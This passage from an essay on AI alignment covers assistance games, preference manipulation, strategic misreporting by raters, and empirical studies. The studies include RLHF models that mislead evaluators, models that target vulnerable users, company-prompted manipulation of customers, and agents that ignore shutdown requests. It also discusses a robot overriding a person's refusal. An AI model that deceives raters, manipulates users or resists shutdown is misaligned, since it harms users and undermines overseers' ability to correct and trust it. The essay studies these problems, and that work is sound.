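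They suggest asking users how they want to be influenced. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This at least uses people's own standards, but a platform that profits from their attention has a reason to ignore what they say. Their answers before and after can also conflict. The viewer might say beforehand that she wants to keep up with jazz, and afterwards that she doesn't miss it.

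### Before or after?

Philosophers and lawyers have had a similar argument about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. The usual test is whether a nudge makes people better off *as judged by themselves*. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three situations. A nudge may help people satisfy clear preferences, as a good road sign does. It may help them overcome a self-control problem. Or people may be content with the result of any of two or more different nudges, sometimes because the nudge itself shaped their later preferences.

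Even the self-control case can be difficult for an AI. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. She later tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. The test favours refusing if she has only given in to temptation, but not if she has changed her mind about how she wants to live. The assistant may not be able to tell which has happened.

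The test is least helpful when the nudge creates the preference. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) discusses people who are nudged into a choice that changes their values. Pettigrew points out that they will approve of the nudge afterwards only because it changed them. The converted Bob passes the test in this way. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) say the test gives no unique answer for such life-changing experiences, since people might be happy whichever way they chose. Paul and Sunstein think considering people's welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether the alternatives are comparable.

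Pettigrew looks for an alternative test by combining the utilities of a person's different selves, but it is hard to decide how much each self should count. If ordinary Bob and the conspiracy theorist count equally, leaving Bob alone scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45 per step and converting him scores (−100 + 100)/2 = 0, so the AI should convert him. Leaving him alone scores higher only if ordinary Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. The weights would have to depend on more than which self came first, because giving Diana's earlier self the same weight would stop the trainer from nudging her.

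Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement is easy to overlook. An AI that kept everyone's values unchanged would cause no illegitimate changes, but it might stop people from outgrowing a prejudice.

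This approach needs a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes a working test for conversations. Its rubric covers cases where an AI distorts someone's value judgments. It excludes cases where the AI helps a user articulate values she already held, where it corrects a factual mistake on which her view depended, and where she considers the AI's perspective and then reaches her own conclusions.

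By these standards Bob and Diana are different, even though their numbers are identical. The trainer can remind Diana of something she already cares about, whereas Bob's AI gives him false beliefs that his new preferences depend on. The reward functions left out this kind of information. The football fan is harder to classify, because the recommender told her nothing false, didn't argue with her and didn't appeal to any value she already held. It changed her tastes through repeated exposure, and friends, schools and radio stations change people's tastes in the same way.

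### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difficulty comes from treating preferences as basic, when people construct them from their values and reasons. If someone prefers one job to another because it is more honest work, her preference depends on what she means by honesty and how much weight she gives it. A ranking of the two jobs doesn't include this information.

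They accept that preferences can serve as a target in simple cases. If people change their minds only because they learn more, an AI can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But people's preferences also change for other reasons. Their preferences drift, they take up new ways of life, or they adapt to bad circumstances by wanting less. Adding up the preferences of all a person's past and future selves doesn't help much, because somebody still has to choose the weights, and because it treats those selves as a series of strangers rather than one person living a life.

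Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe an incentive for manipulation when an AI's reward depends on the instructions it receives. Suppose an assistant scores 0.9 on average when its user asks for a summary and 0.4 when she asks it to check a contract. If it is built to maximize its total score across tasks, it gains by persuading her to ask for summaries instead. They suggest that the AI could have preferences about how to carry out each instruction but none about which instructions it gets, though they say it is unclear how to build such an AI at scale.

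Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning an AI with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. When the user faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision without trying to make it for them. It respects the user's values and lets those values develop without manipulation, and it also considers other people. They argue that RLHF already works a little like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether it suits their own tastes.

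This explains why an assistant shouldn't convert Bob even if he would be delighted afterwards. But a standard against manipulation depends on what counts as manipulation, so the case of the football fan is still a problem. The advantage is that people can settle such cases by debate and agreement, without finding a formula that covers all of them.

Other writers accept the criticism of preferences but want a different replacement. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. They would have AI pursue competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that an AI that aims at good outcomes will discover useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. If honesty were only one goal among several, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. As a fixed limit,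 honesty would protect Bob whichever version of him counted, as long as the AI recognised that the material was false. It wouldn't clearly protect the football fan, because the recommender never told the fan anything.

Kanwal and Tran still base AI objectives on preferences but want to regulate how AI changes those preferences over time. They distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and more abstract values. They say an AI's influence should stay within limits on manipulation and leave these layers coherent, based on accurate beliefs and endorsed on reflection. This describes Alice's situation well, since her wish for a burger and her commitment to her health belong to different layers. But Pettigrew's problem remains, because a change in someone's preferences can itself cause them to endorse that change on reflection.

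Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, defends learning what each person wants. She argues that a model trained on averaged preferences suits nobody particularly well, and that preferences change as people gain expertise. She acknowledges that personalised models could lock in people's values or manipulate them, but thinks safety rules shared by all users can keep these risks manageable. Writing those rules would again require deciding which changes count as manipulation.

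*Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) defends AI advisers that follow a person's aspirations and sense of identity over time. This would give the assistant a reason to take seriously the ambitions behind Alice's first request. Queloz had objected that those in power could use such advisers to manipulate people, since information about who someone hopes to become can also be used to influence her. Lang replies that his design, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties. But this protection depends on the companies that build the advisers following the design, and some of them will profit from changing what their users want.

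## What happens when the AI serves many people?

In the two-player game, the human gains nothing by misleading the assistant about what she wants, because both players receive the same reward. This changes when an assistant serves several people who want different things. Arnaud Fickinger and three co-authors, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, study this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Their assistant maximises a combination of everyone's rewards, usually the sum, while each person cares only about her own.

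The main argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the people and the AI all obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the AI is indifferent between two prospects whenever all the people are, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that other rules may often work better in practice, even for people who accept the theorem as an ideal.

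### Why people misreport

Three flatmates share a robot that has time for one job tonight. Each of them divides ten points among the jobs, and the robot does the job with the highest total. Their honest points are:

| | Cook | Clean | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Cal | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 8 |

If everyone is honest, the robot cleans. But Ana would rather it cooked dinner. If she gives all ten of her points to cooking, cooking gets 13 and cleaning gets 9, so the robot cooks. Ana gains 2 by exaggerating, while Ben and Cal lose 3 each.

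Ben and Cal can exaggerate too. If all three give ten points to their favourite job, the totals are equal and the robot has to choose at random. The points no longer show how much anyone cares about each job, and Cal can still gain by lying. A random choice is worth 3.3 to him on average, but if he pretends that cleaning is his favourite, the robot cleans, which is worth 4 to him. This lie leads to the best job for the group, but it also gives the robot false information about Cal's preferences.

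A better scoring rule can't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule can lead to three or more outcomes and people may have any preferences, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply the result to an AI that learns from demonstrations, since such an AI also turns several people's inputs into one outcome. The theorem doesn't imply that lying usually helps, or that people know enough about one another to lie well.

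Economists have two standard ways around the theorem, which are to charge people for the losses their reports impose on others or to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose three people want a room at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal. If the assistant sets the average, 20.3, the third person can get her 23 degrees by asking for 31. If it sets the middle request, 20, she gains nothing by asking for more. But few real tasks involve preferences this simple, and Fickinger and colleagues consider an assistant that doesn't charge anyone.

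### Making people act on what they claim

People can also manipulate an AI that learns by watching them. Fickinger and colleagues tested an algorithm that pools several people's demonstrations and imitates their average. If Ana wants the robot to spend five hours a week in the garden and Ben's demonstration includes one hour, she should demonstrate nine to bring the average to five. In their simulation on a small grid, the demonstration that served one person best was honest when the other person shared some of her interests, but misleading when they had nothing in common. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, also from 2020, shows that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so people can't rely on manipulation being hard to compute.

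The follow-up compares this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages.

The pranksters sent their messages with almost no effort, but somebody who demonstrates nine hours of gardening has to garden for nine hours. Fickinger and colleagues build a game around this difference. People first take turns controlling the robot, and each gets the value of whatever she makes it do. The robot sees their choices but not what the choices are worth to them. It then picks an action for the whole group.

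Suppose each flatmate controls the robot once, and it then does the job that most of them chose. Cal can make cleaning look like his favourite only by having the robot clean on his turn, which is worth 4 to him, while his real favourite is worth 5. By lying he loses 1 and gains about 0.7, so he does better to be honest. Someone who values the three jobs at 4.8, 4.6 and 0.6 would still lie, because she would lose 0.2 and could gain almost 1.3.

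The follow-up does this calculation for every possible set of preferences in a vote with three people and three options. If people only announce their favourites, a third of these sets can give someone a reason to lie. If they have to demonstrate their favourites, and the demonstration matters as much to them as the robot's later action, the share falls to a ninth.

More rounds of demonstration reduce the incentive further. To change what the robot takes to be his favourite, Cal would have to lie in at least half of his turns. Each flatmate values their favourite job at least 1 point above the next best, so every lie would lose him at least 1 point. No job is worth more than 6 points to any flatmate, so after more than 12 turns each, Cal would lose more by lying than he could gain from the robot's final action. Fickinger and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which holds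 even though nobody is a dictator and there are more than two possible outcomes. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out because people who lie now lose points during their own demonstrations.

This protection works only if a person loses much more by giving a dishonest demonstration than she could gain from the assistant's later actions. In the follow-up's grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when her own demonstration mattered about 100 times as much to her as the robot's action. With a powerful assistant, the assistant's actions matter more than the demonstration. In the paperclip game, for example, the human made two objects and the assistant made 90. The protection is therefore weakest when the assistant is powerful, which is also when its mistakes would matter most.

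Honest demonstrations also reveal too little. Suppose two people value three options at 6, 4 and 0, and at 0, 4 and 6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a form of *shared control* that makes people reveal their full rankings:

1. In each round, every person picks an action, and the robot carries it out only if she hasn't picked it before. People want good results sooner rather than later, so they start with their favourite and work down.
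2. An action scores 1 if it was someone's first choice, 1/2 if it was her second, 1/3 if it was her third, and so on.
3. After each round, the robot may stop and pick any action at random. If it completes all the rounds, it picks one with a probability proportional to its score.

With M possible actions, a purely random choice guarantees only 1/M of the best possible total. Shared control guarantees at least a constant divided by √(M log M) of that total, which is much better when M is large. For the flatmates, shared control barely improves on a random choice. The robot chooses completely at random half the time, and the average total is about 10.1, compared with 10 for a random choice and 13 for cleaning.

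### What honesty costs in RLHF

Developers who train language models usually collect ratings from many people, and a rating has almost no direct consequences for the person who gives it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for combining such ratings are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences. In one of their examples, one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each quality, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, the system chooses A, which has the higher total (1 against 0.75). But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B, the answer she prefers.

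In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But methods that remove the incentive to lie can also produce poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can be limited to 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. Always obeying one rater is strategyproof, but it achieves a total of 1 when almost 10 was possible.

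They propose a compromise similar to choosing the middle thermostat request. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, takes the median for each quality, and allows for errors in the estimates. If the system can adjust every quality independently, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as she rates more examples. They also argue that the result approaches the best possible total as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. That can happen only if the median weight is close to the average. If nine raters slightly dislike a quality and the tenth needs it badly, the average weight may be positive even though the median is negative.

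The average loss may be much smaller than the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies random dictatorship, a strategyproof method that picks one person at random for each decision and does what that person would want. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only when the method picks her, and then the honest report gets her what she wants. Using real people's recorded choices, the paper calculates how much of the best possible improvement over deciding at random this method would lose. The loss was 15.7 per cent for allocating kidneys, 26.0 per cent for language model responses, 31.0 per cent for distributing donated food and 41.8 per cent for trolley problems.

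In theory the loss can be almost total, because a random dictator usually follows the majority, even when most people barely care and a few care enormously. These four sets of choices contained little of that pattern. The figures measure the loss from preventing lies, but the study didn't measure how much people would lie without the protection, so it can't show whether the protection is worth the loss.

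Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they only choose between two answers. A rater who slightly prefers one kind of answer might choose it 60 per cent of the time. If she chooses it every time instead, ordinary RLHF treats this as a strong preference and gives her more influence. If every rater is completely consistent, nobody can exaggerate this way and RLHF becomes strategyproof, but it also no longer learns how strong people's preferences are.

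*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes data collection as a problem of designing incentives for raters who may want to steer the model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) tries to encourage honesty by adjusting each rater's influence over time instead of paying for truthful answers.

### One person's veto against the total

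Even if everyone is honest, an assistant that maximises the sum of people's utilities can have a reason to override one person. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant's action affects only the person holding the switch. The following example uses invented numbers and includes other people whom the action affects.

The flatmates' robot proposes to drill holes for shelves early in the morning. Only Ana is at home, and she has the off switch. The robot thinks the drilling is equally likely to be worth +1 or −4 to her, and she knows which. It also knows how much Ben and Cal would gain in total. Ana is perfectly rational, asking her carries no penalty, and she allows the drilling only if it benefits her.

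| | Ben and Cal gain 3 | Ben and Cal gain 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drill without asking | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait for Ana's decision | 2 | 3.5 |
| Total if Ana objects but the robot drills anyway | −1 | +2 |

When the others gain 3, the robot defers to Ana, because her refusal would mean that drilling does more harm than good. When they gain 6, it drills without asking. It is just as uncertain about her preferences, but her refusal would only mean that the total is 2 instead of 7, which is still a net gain. One person's refusal counts for less when an action affects more people. If a thousand people each gained 0.01, their combined gain of 10 would also outweigh Ana's loss of 4.

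If Ana refused only when the total was negative, the original theorem would apply again and the robot would wait. Designers could therefore give the switch to somebody who decides on everyone's behalf. But that person would have to know what everyone wants, and the robot would have to believe that they were not just protecting their own interests.

Overriding Ana can be justified, since few people think one flatmate should be able to block everything that helps the others. The danger is that the robot may have misjudged the total. If Ben and Cal really gain only 1, drilling against her wishes does a net harm of 3, and she is the only person there who could prevent it.

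Exaggeration makes this worse. Suppose the others gain 8, and Ana will lose either 4 or 10, with equal odds. Either way, she has a reason to claim 10, because only that claim could stop the robot. If the robot expects this, it learns nothing from her claim. It assumes an average loss of 7 and drills, even when she will lose 10 and the total is −2. The assistant in the two-player game could trust a refusal because the human had no reason to mislead it, but with several people it has a reason to discount even a sincere plea to stop.

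The outcome also depends on how much weight each person gets. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell cites a result in which people's weights depend on whose predictions turn out to be correct, so someone whose forecasts keep failing would lose influence. He also mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gains so much from everything that adding up everyone's utility always favours him. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists how a machine should weigh several people's interests as an open problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that when an AI agent serves a developer, an operator and a user at once, deciding whose interests take precedence is a governance choice as well as a technical problem.

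Designers can limit what the majority imposes on one person by setting a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above the floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. On the language model data, this protected the people whom the other methods harmed but lowered average welfare somewhat. Because the extra weight depends on what people report, it could give them another reason to overstate their losses. The floor also applies to a person's average result across all decisions, so Ana could be better off over the year and still be unable to stop the drilling.

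## Do trained AI systems behave as the theory predicts?

Researchers have trained only a few AI systems to play assistance games. Most deployed assistants learn through RLHF, which has a different objective, so their behaviour cannot test a theorem about assistance games, though it can show which incentives arise when training rewards approval.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* helps a human build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan, which serves as θ. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and they share a score that rises by 1 for each correct change and falls by 1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

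The researchers first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the resulting assistant contributed nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. To make training easier, the researchers then rewarded it only for its own blocks and added an extra training signal for correct ones, after which it built 7 per cent of the house. They warn in a footnote that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from placing a block so that it can place the block itself.

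In the method that worked, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to try out moves before choosing one. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The human's block changes fell from 200 to 158, and the finished share of the house rose from 71 to 80 per cent.

Those figures come from games with a simulated human, and the quality of the simulation matters a lot. The researchers recorded five people building houses and compared eight models of human behaviour. The models that chose actions rationally, or rationally with some noise, built much faster than real people, predicted real people's moves badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that imitated the recordings and added some planning produced the best ones. This suggests that an assistant trained with rational or noisily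 rational simulated humans will be poorly prepared for real people, though it doesn't contradict the theorems about such humans.

Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with this assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained only to imitate a human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for the imitator. This assistant also learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the other wrong ones, as an assistant that treats a correction as evidence about θ should.

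The study has no full RLHF baseline, because raters would have had to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The imitator corresponds only to the stage before RLHF, in which a model copies human examples. The experiment also provides little evidence about control, since the game has no off switch and gives the assistant almost no way to mislead anyone.

During training, the computer could score every block exactly because it had drawn the plan, but outside a game nobody has a list of what people really want. *AssistanceZero* sketches a version for language models in which written task descriptions stand in for θ, one model plays the user, and another judges whether the task got done. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it would still be rewarded for fooling the judge, so this approach depends on a judge that is harder to fool than a person. For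 programming, hidden tests could judge the work, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that its user would never notice.

### Games simple enough for a guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a much simpler game, in which the human acts once each round and the assistant responds once. Even this game has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies when θ can take ten values and each player has five actions.

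The paper avoids this problem by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item has the form "if you do this, I will do that", and a human who knows the menu picks the item that best suits her θ. Adding an item usually helps less when the menu is already long, because she may already have a good option. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient methods for problems that have it guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

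With the paper's algorithms, the average reward over many rounds approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Halving any shortfall from that 63 per cent level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

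The guarantee requires the human to run her half of the algorithm, which real people won't do. The assistant must also see the reward after each round. In the original assistance game it never sees the reward, which was one reason to think it had no signal to tamper with. A guarantee about total reward doesn't directly cover deference. Because each round is separate, the result also doesn't apply to a long task with one fixed goal, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

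*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a single human action can reveal the goal. In the paper's example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block first. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

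Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 20 per cent and assumes that the human ignores it. Someone building A must place her block at the side, while someone building B could start with either position. If she places it at the side, the robot's probability for A rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it places its own block on top and completes B. If she starts on top, it also completes B. She has no way to get shape A. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, however rational it believes her to be.

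A robot that expects her to signal her goal does better. It infers that if she wanted B, she would start on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. She can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start, and signaling has no downside for her. The paper proves that when every goal has its own signal with no downside, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution and takes about as little computation as if the robot already knew the goal.

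People who don't know the convention can be worse off because of it. The following averages use the paper's scoring and assume the human wants shape A 20 per cent of the time.

| | Human signals | Human ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects signals | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Robot doesn't expect signals | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that expecting signals makes the robot more responsive to the human, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This holds in the sense that she can always get what she wants once she knows how to ask. They call such a robot corrigible, but they mean that it responds to her cues about the goal, and their game doesn't include a shutdown order.

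In most assistance games, signalling reduces reward or one action fits several goals. The assistant then faces the full problem of planning under uncertainty, which is intractable to solve exactly. *AssistanceZero* produces useful behaviour by approximating the solution, but without any guarantee. All these methods also need a model of how people act, which the theory doesn't provide.

### What RLHF rewards when raters see only part of the work

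In an assistance game, both players' reward depends on what the human really wants. RLHF is two steps removed from that. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, whether people with limited time judge it correct, and what a reward model predicts those people will judge. Training maximises the reward model's score. In the usual version of RLHF, raters also compare only the last reply in a conversation, which gives the model little reason to ask a question that would help later.

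Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that RLHF can go wrong when raters see only part of what an assistant did. A rater then judges the work by what she believes happened, so with unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy whose work looks best to her on average.

For any policy, let O be the average amount by which raters overrate its work, and U the average amount by which they underrate it. Then

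apparent value − true value = O − U.

Suppose the truly best policy has a true value of 6 and an apparent value of 5, while the policy that RLHF prefers has a true value of 4 and an apparent value of 7. O − U, the apparent value minus the true value, is −1 for the best policy and 3 for the other. For it to increase, O must go up, U must go down, or both. If O went up, the assistant is gaining approval because people overrate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. If U went down, the assistant is giving up real value so that people underrate it less, which they call *overjustification*. The same argument works for any numbers, as long as each policy is best by one standard and not by the other.

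Overjustification can be wasteful. For example, a doctoral student who meets her supervisor for an hour a week could describe the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. If she instead spends the whole hour proving how hard she worked, her supervisor is better informed, but she gets less out of the meeting.

RLHF can teach an assistant to hide errors or to report too much, depending on how raters interpret an empty log. In one example, an assistant installs software and raters see only the log. If they assume an empty log means the assistant never tried, when it may have failed and hidden the errors, RLHF can teach it to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves the log empty unless the assistant prints a long record that people would rather not read. If raters suspect an empty log means the assistant skipped the job, RLHF can teach it to print the record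 anyway. So telling raters to be more suspicious won't fix both problems.

A better remedy would be to give the learning algorithm information about what raters can see and what they believe. In four small tests, this produced the best behaviour three times, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF never produced it. In the fourth test, a successful installation looked the same to raters whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so even with a perfect model of the raters, the algorithm couldn't have learned from their ratings how much they minded the suppression.

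The theorem covers policies that training has fully optimised, and it doesn't predict how large either fault will be. For that, we need experiments.

### Manipulation that models learned from feedback

Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF, without trying to make them misleading. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, using 250 problems for each task. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

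After RLHF, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, although the models were hardly more accurate. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the reading task, so they caught fewer errors than they would have by guessing at random. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

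The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people tried but failed more thorough ones. Its training reward explains this. The researchers had noticed that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward imitated raters' habits and did not use their actual ratings, but the resulting code still misled people.

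The researchers also tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. A test that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

Companies can also train models on ratings from their own users, who are easier to influence than paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models this way with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 conversations with randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable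 user. Real users may react differently from simulated ones, so the experiment shows that this training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often it does.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update included other changes, so the ratings may not be the only cause. But more sycophancy is what the theory of feedback tampering would predict for a system that maximises approval.

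### Manipulation that a prompt ordered

Two large studies from 2026 tested something different, which is whether a model will manipulate people when its instructions give it a reason to.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, while the others read cards that argued for one side. When a prompt told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 per cent of its replies about policy contained at least one. When the prompt gave it a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone, the figure was 8.8 per cent.

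More frequent manipulation didn't reliably increase influence. On policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between them, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. In the finance and health experiments, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that companies put on their websites. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then added a line to the company's instructions telling the model to promote the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her tight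 finances as a reason to take it.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed such orders, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to do so. The nine open-source models promoted the chosen option in 14 per cent of replies with no instruction and 54 per cent with a plain one. The figure rose to 69 per cent when the prompt offered points for success and told the model to consider the customer's fears. The exception among the 15, GPT-6.1-sol, never went above 2.1 per cent under any instruction, so this kind of obedience is evidently avoidable.

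The models' orders came from a prompt, so these results don't show that feedback taught them to manipulate. The results also aren't evidence against assistance games. If the company is the human in the game and cares only about selling vouchers, an assistant that serves the company's preferences perfectly will push the voucher. The customer is only part of the environment in that game. She would get some protection if the shared reward included her interests, but someone has to decide to include them before the game begins.

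### What shutdown tests measure

Results from shutdown tests seem closer to the theory's predictions. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven current models with shutdown requests during software tasks, a total of 63,000 times. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised person. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks. The highest rate for any model in any setting was 11.7 per cent.

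The theory of a fixed objective predicts some of these failures. In 12 to 26 per cent of them, depending on the setting, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, much like the delivery robot that disabled its switch. Other models' stated reason was that they had nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, which could also lead an assistant that is uncertain about human preferences to ignore it. Many failures came with no explanation, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

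Doubts about who sent the request don't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. But failure rates were mostly higher when models couldn't check, and one model then ignored nearly half of the requests on the command-line tasks. Some of the models that obeyed most readily also stopped for fake requests planted in the files they were reading. People wouldn't want an assistant to do that, so a low failure rate alone doesn't prove good judgment.

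These results don't show whether an assistant with a preference-based objective would accept shutdown. Developers trained these models to follow instructions, so a model can stop because it has learned to obey, even if it has no uncertainty about what people want. To test the off-switch theorem, researchers would have to vary the quantities in it, such as how likely the proposed action is to do harm or how reliable the person giving the order is, and check whether the model's compliance changes with Δ. Biyani and colleagues instead varied the wording and timing of the request, because they wanted to know whether current agents stop when told to.

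A more serious failure would raise the same difficulty. Suppose AI agents in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems, mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. An assistant in an assistance game also has a reason to learn more about its reward. But a test's scoring rule is a poor guide to what people want, and a system with the fixed aim of scoring well would also look for that rule. The agents would clearly have bypassed people, but the break-in alone wouldn't show which objective, if any, they were pursuing.

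### Does training install the objective it uses?

Rohin Shah's objection applies to every attempt to build an assistance game with today's methods. Deep learning searches through a vast number of programs for one that scores well in training. The intelligence is in that program, which designers don't write. They only constrain what it does on the training inputs, and many programs would behave identically on those inputs. Some might keep track of what people could want and look for evidence about it, as the theory requires, while others might reach the same behaviour another way.

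The Minecraft assistant that broke the remaining wrong blocks after a correction may have revised its beliefs about the plan. It may instead have learned a habit, "when the human breaks a block, break others like it", which involves no beliefs about the human. Both would earn the same reward on ordinary houses, but they could lead to different behavior in an unfamiliar situation, such as when a human breaks a block by accident.

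The designers wrote *AssistanceZero*'s search procedure and gave it explicit predictions about the goal, so the system seems well placed to answer Shah. But when the researchers switched off the search and let the trained network choose moves directly, it did just as well, building 27.3 per cent of the house. The network had learned the behaviour, and nobody designed how it chooses its moves. Developers would be tempted to deploy this version because it needs less computation.

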